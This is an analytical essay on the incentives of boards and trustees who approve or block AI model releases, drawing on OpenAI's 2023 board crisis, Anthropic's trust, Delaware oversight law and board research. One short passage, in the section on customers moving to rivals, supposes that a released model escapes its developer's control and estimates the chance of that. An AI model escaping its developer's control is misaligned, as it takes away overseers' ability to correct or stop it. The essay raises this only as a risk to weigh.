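An overseer who blocks a release can lose her post, and one who approves a harmful model can face a lawsuit. Either decision can affect her reputation. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

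On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, whom they also removed as chair. The four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no public examples.

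The directors of OpenAI's non-profit chose one another, so investors and employees could not vote them out. Altman's dismissal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion, and TIME attributes his return to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares. Sutskever changed sides within three days and signed the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would come back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed.

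The law firm WilmerHale finished a review of Altman's dismissal in March 2024. It found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, though Stokel-Walker describes the precise dynamics as still contested. According to OpenAI's summary, the directors had acted within their authority, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only this summary, and two directors who had joined after the dismissal supervised the review.

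Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety procedures. If she is right, the board's distrust of Altman is hard to separate from its safety concerns, because directors can't oversee safety if they doubt what the chief executive tells them. But her account doesn't show that the board was trying to stop a dangerous model.

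The independent directors owned no OpenAI shares, and nobody had the legal power to dismiss them. Toner and McCauley still lost their seats within a week. Secure tenure protects an overseer from being voted out, but does little against pressure to resign when the company might otherwise collapse.

### What a refusal costs

Suppose refusing a release raises a trustee's chance of losing her $400,000 post by 10 percentage points, and she would otherwise expect to keep it for three more years. Her expected loss is

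0.10 × 3 × $400,000 = $120,000

If the refusal lowers the share price by 10%, a director with one annual award of $325,000 in shares loses $32,500. The trustee's fee is fixed and she owns no shares, yet refusing costs her almost four times as much. The two losses would be equal if the refusal raised her chance of removal by only 2.7 percentage points.

The assumed three years may be too long. At least five trustees have left Anthropic's trust since 2023, and none served that long. Two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, finished their terms in January 2026, according to CIOL. If a trustee expected to stay only another 18 months, the refusal would cost her $60,000.

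A director can lose her seat as well as money on her shares. Anthropic's basic package for outside directors is worth $425,000 a year, so a 10-point higher chance of removal costs a director an expected $127,500 over three years. But the people who decide whether she stays may want her to refuse. The table shows how much difference this makes, using the same 10-point change and 10% fall in the share price.

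| Overseer | Who decides whether she stays | Change in her chance of removal if she refuses | Her expected gain or loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee whose colleagues support her | The other trustees | None | None |
| Trustee whose colleagues want the release | The other trustees | 10 points higher | −$120,000 |
| Director elected by a trust that wants a delay | The trust | 10 points lower | +$95,000 |
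| Director elected by founders who want the release | The founders | 10 points higher | −$160,000 |

Anthropic set up its trust partly to make directors accountable through the threat of removal. If directors expect the trust to replace anyone who approves a dangerous model, that threat can outweigh the loss on a year's shares. It would have less effect on Vas Narasimhan, whose existing holding would lose about $1.5 million if the shares fell 10%.

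The threat of removal is weakest against the seventh director, who may hold the deciding vote, because the trust can't remove that director without the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The founders could therefore protect a seventh director whose votes they liked. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, warns in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trustees might be unable to remove a majority of the board.

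Directors elected by the trust also owe duties to Anthropic's shareholders. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that this was one reason that what happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. He meant to reassure investors and customers, but the same duties could discourage a director from taking drastic action when it is justified.

### Who reappoints the trustees

Anthropic says trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The company has some influence over the choice, because existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to its announcement of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment. The announcement doesn't say whether the trustees also consult the company before renewing a colleague's term.

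The trust's founding agreement would presumably settle this, but loops reported on 7 October 2026 that it was not public and might contain further rules on choosing trustees. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust's rules as still undisclosed. A trustee who opposes executives risks her post only if her colleagues also disagree with her, provided executives have no say in renewals. If they can quietly discourage a renewal, she may face the full $120,000 cost whenever she opposes them.

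### Renewable terms and long single terms

A trustee with a one-year term who blocks a model's release in March may need her colleagues' votes to keep her seat that summer. The trust could instead give her a single six-year term and allow her removal only for misconduct. Blocking a release would then have no effect on how long she served.

Evidence from China suggests that overseers speak more freely when they depend less on the person who chose them. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna, 2016) studied Chinese listed companies, where the chair usually selects the independent directors. It found that directors were more likely to dissent around the time the chair left or shortly before they left themselves. Trouble at a company may cause both departures and dissent, so this doesn't prove that longer terms would make directors bolder.

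Long terms also make it harder to replace the whole trust. If five trustees served five-year terms and one term ended each year, replacing a majority through ordinary appointments would take three years. With one-year terms, the entire membership could change within a year.

A single term has drawbacks, however. The trust would have to keep a careless trustee who had done nothing bad enough to justify removal, and someone who knew the field well in her first year might be out of date by her sixth. Near the end of her term, she might also consider a job at the company, so the trust would still need a cooling-off period. And a long term doesn't keep people who want to leave, as several of Anthropic's trustees have done. A single term of about five years would avoid annual renewals without asking for a commitment that puts off too many candidates.

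Short terms make it easier for the trust to hold the directors it elects to its purpose. According to The Standard, large American companies have mostly moved to annual elections for all directors, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic plans to adopt staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove a director on a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

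Staggered terms would protect a cautious director from angry investors. But if they also prevented the trust from removing its own directors, they would protect a director who ignored the trust's warnings. Anthropic would do better to give trustees long terms and let them easily replace the directors they elect.

### The duty to monitor

Directors of Delaware companies have a duty to monitor the company as well as to make careful decisions. The duty to monitor is usually called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that paid about $250 million following an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps them informed about the company's compliance with the law.

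A shareholder who sues under *Caremark* can argue either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for monitoring the company, or that they had one but deliberately ignored its warnings. Either way, she has to show bad faith, which makes these suits very hard to win. A director who tries to monitor the company but does it badly hasn't breached the duty of oversight.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a court will look closely at whether directors monitored the company's central risk. Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria in 2015, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. Managers had received positive tests for listeria, but the board's minutes contained no sign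 that the directors had heard about them.

Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers had discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court still allowed the suit to continue, reasoning that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream and that the directors needed their own way of monitoring it.

A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't discuss safety regularly. The directors allegedly treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem and left the aircraft in service until the second. The judge let the claims against the directors proceed, and the directors settled without admitting wrongdoing.

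Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety committees, so a shareholder could hardly argue that their boards had no oversight system. A suit would more likely concern a warning that directors had received and ignored, such as an alarming report from an embedded evaluator. The risk of such a suit gives directors a reason to take these reports seriously, but it may also tempt executives to keep bad news out of board papers.

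*Caremark* applies most clearly when a company breaks the law. A court largely dismissed a similar suit against Citigroup's directors in 2009, because losing money on risky mortgages was a business risk rather than illegal conduct. If no law forbids releasing a dangerous model, directors who approved the release may be able to argue that it, too, was a business risk.

California narrowed this gap with Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but that is trivial for Anthropic or OpenAI, and the company pays it, not the directors. But a director who knowingly lets the company ignore its framework is now letting it break the law, which makes a *Caremark* suit against her more plausible.

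### Who pays after a lawsuit

Few directors pay anything from their own pockets. A Delaware company can adopt an exculpation clause, a charter term that frees directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness, even gross negligence. The clause can't cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law. It would usually protect a director who approves a dangerous model after skimming the test results, but it could not protect one who knows that the tests have been falsified.

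The company can also indemnify a director, meaning it pays her legal costs and often her settlements. It generally can't reimburse what she pays to settle a suit brought on the company's own behalf, such as a *Caremark* claim, because it would be returning the money she had paid it. Companies therefore buy insurance that covers directors when the company can't.

Insurers paid the whole $237.5 million settlement in the Boeing case. The money went to Boeing rather than the families of the dead because the suit concerned the company's losses, which were more than $20 billion. The settlement recovered about 1% of them. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) searched 25 years of American cases involving public companies and found only 13 in which outside directors had paid damages, settlements or legal costs themselves.

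Even a $1 million payment is a weak deterrent if a director is unlikely to have to make it. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and that if it did, she would have a 5% chance of having to pay $1 million herself. Her expected cost from approving the release is $1,000, compared with the $32,500 she would lose on her shares by refusing.

A developer could leave the exculpation clause out of its charter or require directors to pay the first $200,000 of any settlement. Candidates might then refuse to join, and those who did join might block safe models, since nobody sues over the benefits lost when a model is withheld. Making directors pay for failing to read the evidence would be more sensible than making them pay for every bad outcome. The *Caremark* standard already makes roughly this distinction, though it covers only the worst failures.

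Anthropic's flotation created another legal risk for its directors. Under American securities law, investors can sue a company's directors if the document it filed to sell shares was materially misleading. An outside director can defend herself by showing that she investigated reasonably. Exculpation clauses don't protect directors from these claims. Directors of the telecoms company WorldCom paid about $25 million of their own money to settle such claims.

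Mowshowitz, a commentator, thinks Anthropic's filing considerably plays down the dangers of AI. The filing lists many risks, though, and his opinion is not a finding that it was misleading. The threat of suits over misleading filings encourages directors to disclose dangers to investors, but it doesn't require them to hold back a dangerous model if the company has described its risks accurately.

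### What public benefit status changes

Public benefit status helps directors who refuse a profitable release more than it threatens those who approve a harmful one. Israel told TIME that it gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Shareholders would find it harder to sue directors for putting safety ahead of profit, but he knew of no way for the public to sue them for putting profit ahead of safety.

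The protection of public benefit corporation status matters most when someone offers to buy the company. Gadinis, quoted by Boston 25 News, thinks Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they considered him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the effect on the public before accepting. They need this protection less for an ordinary decision to delay a model, because Delaware courts already give directors wide discretion over business decisions.

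Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In an unlisted company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would have been worth about $28 billion at Anthropic's flotation price. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. At $83 a share, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would have been enough. The flotation therefore let a moderately wealthy charity buy enough shares to sue over safety.

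Such a charity would probably lose, because Delaware's test for these balancing decisions is lenient and ordinary shareholdings don't count as a conflict of interest. Even so, a suit could force directors to defend how they weighed the public's interests, and the charity could seek a court order against a decision even if the directors owed no damages.

Anthropic's trustees may face legal pressure to approve releases. The trust's designers have written that the company and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. People harmed by a model apparently can't enforce it or sue over an approval. If the agreement doesn't protect trustees against baseless suits, those who profit from a release can threaten to sue trustees who refuse it.

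People hurt by a model can sue the company, and sometimes an executive too. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. They alleged that the company had rushed the model to market despite safety concerns. OpenAI denies liability. Exculpation clauses don't protect directors from claims by third parties, but plaintiffs would have to show that an outside director took part in the wrongdoing, because sitting on the board isn't enough to make her liable.

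A change to Delaware law in March 2025 made it harder for shareholders to gather evidence before suing. They can now usually inspect only formal records, such as board minutes and the papers directors received, and not emails. A company with thorough minutes can use them to defend itself. But if directors never wrote down why they approved a release, shareholders have less to examine. A court can, however, order a company without minutes to produce an equivalent record.

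### Who notices a good refusal

Suppose an overseer faces ten releases, each with a 2% chance of disaster. If she approves them all, she has an 82% chance of a clean record, which most people will take to mean that she judged the risks well. If she refuses them all, nobody learns whether any would have caused a disaster, so she can't prove that she prevented one. If a rival then releases a similar model without trouble, her refusal will look foolish, even though she put the chance of that result at 98%.

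Directors suffer reputational penalties after visible failures. *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* (Suraj Srinivasan, 2005) examines American companies that had to correct their accounts. Among those that had overstated their profits, 48% of outside directors left within three years, compared with 33% at companies with similar performance. Directors of the overstating companies also lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards. Few of them were penalized by lawsuits or regulators, so damage to their reputations hurt them much more than legal penalties did.

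Directors may fear approving a model that soon causes obvious harm, but have little reputation to gain by stopping one with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, because a disaster that never happened leaves no evidence. False financial accounts, by contrast, are eventually discovered at the company that published them.

The effect of reputation also depends on whose opinion an overseer values. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Boston 25 News that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" really think their work is good for humanity. A director who wants a board seat at another technology company may worry about seeming hostile to the industry. Ben Bernanke has less reason to worry, because he had run the Federal Reserve and won a Nobel Prize before Anthropic's trust appointed him. But economists can't easily tell whether he judged a model's biological risks correctly, so their good opinion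 of him doesn't reward careful work on that question.

Publishing directors' votes can make their independence more visible. China requires listed companies to disclose how independent directors vote. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao, 2016) found that directors earlier in their careers were more likely to dissent, and that dissenters eventually gained more seats on other boards. Most of these votes concerned ordinary business matters that outsiders could judge, so dissent over an unreleased AI model might not earn a director the same credit.

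Publishing whole discussions can discourage dissent. In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and would become public after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. An AI developer's board should therefore publish its votes and short written reasons, but keep its discussions private.

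The reasons could include a prediction that others can check. An overseer might write that, even with the company's planned safeguards, the model will give useful help with more than 5% of a set of dangerous requests. If a later test finds 12%, she has evidence that her concern was justified, without waiting for an accident. A result of 1% would show that she had been too cautious or that the safeguards worked better than she expected.

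Publishing some of an overseer's reasons for her vote would help criminals by revealing what a model can do or how to defeat its safeguards. The board could publish the vote immediately and release the details once it had fixed the problem, with an outside evaluator keeping a copy of the original statement so that nobody could rewrite it. A written objection would also help the overseer in court. If the board outvoted her and the model then caused a disaster, her colleagues would have to explain why they had ignored a recorded warning.

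## Where lessons from other boards and firms stop applying

Most of what researchers know about overseers' incentives comes from studies of polluting factories, banks and financial audits. Some of it applies to AI developers with little change. An evaluation firm that hopes to keep a developer's business, for example, is in much the same position as a pollution auditor in Gujarat. A director's position is different, because she decides as one member of a group and gets most of her information from the executives whose work she checks.

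### Fining the company or paying the director

A fine takes money from a company's owners, so a director bears it only through her own shares. If a regulator fined a $1.5 trillion AI developer $1 billion, a director with $325,000 in shares would lose about $217, and a trustee without shares would lose nothing.

A much larger charge could change which kind of pay is safest. For disasters too big for private insurers, Trout suggests that the government could charge developers premiums that rise with the risk they create, which would act as a tax on risk. In the earlier example, a release adds 10% to the company's value, while a disaster destroys the company and causes outside harm worth ten times the company's value. At a 2% chance of disaster, the expected outside harm is 20% of the company's value. If the government charged that amount before the release, the company would lose 10% of its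 value overall even if the model worked perfectly.

A director with $325,000 in shares would then expect to lose $38,350 by approving the release, instead of gaining $25,350. She would oppose any release with a risk above 0.9%, the limit when everyone's losses are counted. An accurate tax on risk would therefore make shares a good way to pay overseers. But the tax authority would have to know the risk that the board is struggling to estimate.

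Even a large financial incentive for the company may not move the people who run it. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. This is only his intuition, but he also points out that the industry's leaders describe the race to build advanced AI as a contest over humanity's future, and people who believe that may not slow down to save money.

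### One vote among seven

A director's vote changes the result only if her colleagues are evenly split. Suppose a board has seven members, and each of the other six has an independent 80% chance of voting for a release. They will split three to three 8.2% of the time. If blocking the release would reduce the value of her shares by $32,500, voting against it costs her about $2,700 on average, because the release usually goes ahead anyway.

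The risk to her seat doesn't shrink in the same way, because the people who elect her can punish her for her vote even when she is outvoted. If voting against the release makes her 10 percentage points more likely to lose her seat, it still costs her the $127,500 calculated earlier. Secure tenure therefore matters more on a board than for someone who decides alone.

Sharing the decision also weakens penalties for approving a release that causes a disaster. Suppose the penalty is $1 million per director and the release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If all seven directors have to pay regardless of how they voted, voting for the release costs a director about $1,600 on average. If only those who supported it have to pay, her vote costs her $20,000. But she can then avoid the penalty by opposing a release that she knows will pass, without making anyone safer.

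People may also feel less responsible for a decision they share. Hart and Zingales's account of amoral drift among shareholders relies on this, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested a similar idea in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. Participants could take money and let a mouse die, or give up the money and save the mouse. In groups of eight, all eight mice died if at least one member took the money. More people took it in these groups than when deciding alone about one mouse. The comparison with a board is loose, because a board needs a majority to approve a release, but a director who expects to be outvoted may also think that their own choice won't change the outcome.

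Directors talk before they vote, and a respected objector may persuade the others. But groups can be bad at sharing what their members know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave members of student groups different facts about candidates for a student office. The groups often missed the best candidate because they didn't put their facts together. On an AI developer's board, the one director who has read the failed tests would need to make sure the others discussed them.

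Each vote is more likely to decide the outcome in a smaller group. On a committee of three, with the same 80% odds, her two colleagues would split 32% of the time.

### What executives tell the board

*What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) used the minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards saw only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed, asked for further information on about 8%, and rarely disagreed with the chief executive. The executives may have made good proposals, but a board that sees only one option depends heavily on whoever chose it.

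Outside directors do sometimes know a company well, however. Ravina and Sapienza (2010), in *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, found that independent directors made almost as much money from buying their own company's shares as its executives did, so they evidently understood its financial prospects. Judging whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon takes more specialized knowledge, and fewer directors could do it without the executives' help.

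OpenAI's board complained about this dependence when it dismissed Altman. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes the board's statement that his lack of candor was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities." The paper proposes a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. The committee would give directors time for safety, but it wouldn't help much if its members saw only the papers executives chose to give them.

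Better-designed pay can't make up for missing information. Suppose 10 of a developer's next 100 models each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the other 90 each have a 0.1% chance. If executives write the same reassuring summary for all of them, a director can know only that the average risk is 0.59%. She will approve all 100 if her pay leads her to refuse models only above a 0.9% risk, and refuse all 100 if a harsher penalty lowers that limit to 0.5%. She would need the test results to refuse the dangerous 10 and approve the rest.

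In the mathematical model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007), a chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also gives the board more grounds to interfere. He may therefore tell a strict board less than a friendly one. Embedded evaluators offer a way around this problem if they can report directly to the directors, and a developer should arrange that before it changes how directors are paid.

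### What banks have that AI developers lack

Rules on bankers' pay work, to the extent that they do, because other institutions make it public when a bank is in trouble. The table shows how much of this outside reporting exists for AI developers.

| What bank pay reform relies on | At banks | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Losses that people can observe | Bad decisions come to light often enough for regulators to choose a deferral period | Many small incidents, but no record of disasters |
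| Traded debt | Bond prices fall when lenders expect trouble | Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have traded bonds; Anthropic has relied mainly on selling shares |
| A legal definition of failure | American law sets a minimum level of capital | Some state laws define catastrophic harm, but not when a developer has failed |
| A standing supervisor | Examiners with legal powers | Evaluators whom developers have chosen to admit |

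California's Senate Bill 53 should gradually improve the record of incidents, because it requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But data on many small incidents may be of little help in predicting when a disaster would occur.

Debt prices are useful to banks because they move before a bank fails. *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro, 2015) suggests tying bank executives' pay partly to the cost of insuring the bank's debt against default. An executive who took too much risk would then lose money as soon as lenders began to worry that the bank would default.

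Relying on lenders for oversight would work badly at Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its flotation and a private share sale alongside it. Most lenders would therefore have little reason to worry about being repaid. Some potential lenders also have other interests. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers to help finance the payments and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November 2026. It would want its loans repaid, but also want Anthropic to grow and buy more equipment.

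Debt prices, like debt-like pay, leave out harm to the public. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of a disaster after which lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar. Lenders would charge about 0.6 percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk. They would charge no more if the disaster also killed a million people, as long as they still recovered 40 cents on the dollar.

An American bank counts as critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, so nobody has to argue about whether it has failed. Regulators must then normally act to close it within 90 days. AI developers could borrow a definition of catastrophe for their pay contracts from Senate Bill 53, which describes one as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Executives then couldn't decide for themselves what counted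 as a catastrophe, though they could still dispute whether their model had contributed to it.

A bank's supervisor can also insist that the bank cut someone's pay. Embedded evaluators can report what they find, but they have no power over anyone's deferred pay.

### Disasters that leave nobody to pay

Deferred pay is a poor incentive to prevent a disaster that would destroy the company. If the company goes bankrupt, the amount a director loses hardly depends on how many people are hurt. She may even keep her deferred pay if an outside agent holds it or if the government rescues the company.

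Deferred pay, however large, can't deter a director from risking a disaster that would kill her too, because she can't lose money after she is dead. Concern for her own life might still make her cautious. Suppose she values it at $10 million, as in the earlier calculation of outside harm, and would gain $32,500 on her shares from a successful release. She would approve any release with less than about a 1 in 300 chance of killing everyone. If all 8 billion lives are valued at the same rate, a release that brings the company and its customers $300 billion is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 1 in 270,000. A director who considers only her own survival and money could therefore accept almost 900 times too much risk.

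Removing a director's shares would help, because she would then have no financial gain to weigh against her life. Trout argues that measures against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the same failures could cause both. Deferred pay could help in the same limited way, by penalizing a director who ignored warning signs of a survivable disaster.

### Who can reverse a refusal

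A developer could pay overseers a fixed cash fee, bar them from owning its shares, give them a single five-year term and let evaluators report to them directly. How much this achieves depends on how often the people who control the company overrule the overseers. Suppose these terms raise the chance that overseers refuse to approve a dangerous model from 20% to 50%. The chance that the model is stopped then rises from 18% to 45% if the people in control reverse one refusal in ten, but only from 2% to 5% if they reverse nine in ten.

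At Anthropic, the package would help most if it also covered the directors the trust elects, since they vote on releases. The package may become more valuable with time. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely, but thinks the trust will run it once enough of them have left. The trustees will inherit whatever pay and tenure rules exist by then, so Anthropic would do well to settle those rules while the founders are still in control.

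Research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, gives some support for longer terms. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the managers from caring only about profit. These companies also tend to do well when the foundation's directors see themselves as "virtual owners". According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to develop this attitude during one-year terms. But the research comes from ordinary businesses, where foundations and managers have less reason to disagree about whether a product is dangerous.

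OpenAI is the best place for the package because the foundation's safety committee can halt a release itself. But the members' pay would not affect the foundation's own stake in the company, and the committee would still need the wider board's support if executives threatened to leave.

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, changing directors' pay will achieve very little if the controlling founders are determined to release a model. It can still help, because a director who doesn't depend on her fee can resign and explain why, and the founders may give way to avoid the publicity. But a law that lets a regulator stop the release would do much more, since the founders can't replace the regulator.

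A parent company can overrule a subsidiary's board even more easily. Directors of a wholly owned Delaware subsidiary generally have to run it for the parent's benefit. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for more legal independence, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. The Ben & Jerry's directors had far more formal protection than DeepMind did, and Unilever still bypassed them. Anyone who wants to change overseers' incentives at a laboratory owned by another company should begin with the parent's board.

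### When customers go to a rival

Even if a refusal to release a model stands, it may fail to protect the public because customers may buy a more dangerous model elsewhere. Suppose a careful developer's new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, a rival's would have a 4% chance if it served the same customers, and the risk grows in proportion to use. Blocking the careful developer's model lowers the risk to 1.2% if 30% of the customers switch to the rival and the rest keep older, safe systems, but raises it to 3.2% if 80% switch.

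The refusal increases the risk when the share of customers who switch exceeds the careful model's risk divided by the rival's, a ratio of 50% here. If the rival is equally careful, the refusal can't increase the risk, but it may not reduce it.

Some dangers don't depend on the number of customers. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model, so a careful developer that withholds its model achieves almost nothing if a rival's would help him just as much. Withholding does more against the danger that a model will escape its developer's control. Suppose the chance of escape is 2% for the careful developer's model and, independently, 4% for the rival's. The chance of at least one escape is 5.9% if both companies release their models and 4% if only the rival does, even if every customer switches to the rival.

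The length of a delay matters as well. A developer that waits three months for more tests will lose few customers if its nearest rival is six months behind. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, all then at OpenAI) points out that being first isn't always an advantage. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules.

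AI developers do seem to lose some revenue growth when they fall behind. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considers slow by the company's standards. He attributes this partly to stronger models from rivals. Executives can use this to argue against any delay, even though a company growing this fast is hardly losing its customers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic thinks it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Even a trustee with no shares would have to answer these arguments.

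Improving the overseers at one developer does little to prevent mistakes at the others. If five developers can each build the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. Better overseers at one developer might cut its chance of error to 1%, but the overall chance of release would fall only to 35%. If all five improved as much, it would fall to 4.9%.

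### Rules for the whole industry

Askell and colleagues describe the competition between developers as a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. For example, two developers might each choose between testing a new model properly and releasing it at once. If both test, each makes $100 billion. If both hurry, they divide the market in the same way, but accidents cost each $30 billion, leaving $70 billion. If only one hurries, it makes $130 billion and the other makes $40 billion. Each company makes $30 billion more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and make $70 billion each.

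A director with shares would vote to hurry even if she understood all this. A fixed fee would free her to vote for testing, but her company would then fall from $70 billion to $40 billion while its rival carried on. A penalty of more than $30 billion for skipping the tests would change both companies' choice, but California's maximum penalty is $1 million.

Askell and colleagues argue that developers cooperate more easily when they trust one another, gain a lot if everyone is careful, lose a lot if nobody is, lose little if a rival breaks its word, and gain little by breaking their own. In the example, if customers avoided untested models so that being the only company to hurry brought in just $95 billion, a company that trusted its rival to test would do better to test too. Trout adds that an AI accident as notorious as Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, could damage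 every developer's reputation, so each has some reason to want the others to be careful.

Binding rules reduce the need for trust. Drug companies, like AI developers, profit from reaching the market first. Askell and colleagues think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety mainly because regulation, liability and customers punish unsafe products more reliably than they do in AI. Laws also avoid the antitrust claims that competitors may face if they agree among themselves to hold back products. But developers can move to countries with weaker rules, and if a rule covers only some developers, customers may switch to the others.

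An industry-wide rule would also make it easier for individual overseers to object. If every developer has to run the same tests, a delay might cut the share price by 2% instead of 10%, and a director with $325,000 in shares would lose $6,500 instead of $32,500. The employees who own shares would lose less too, so they would have less reason to turn against her.
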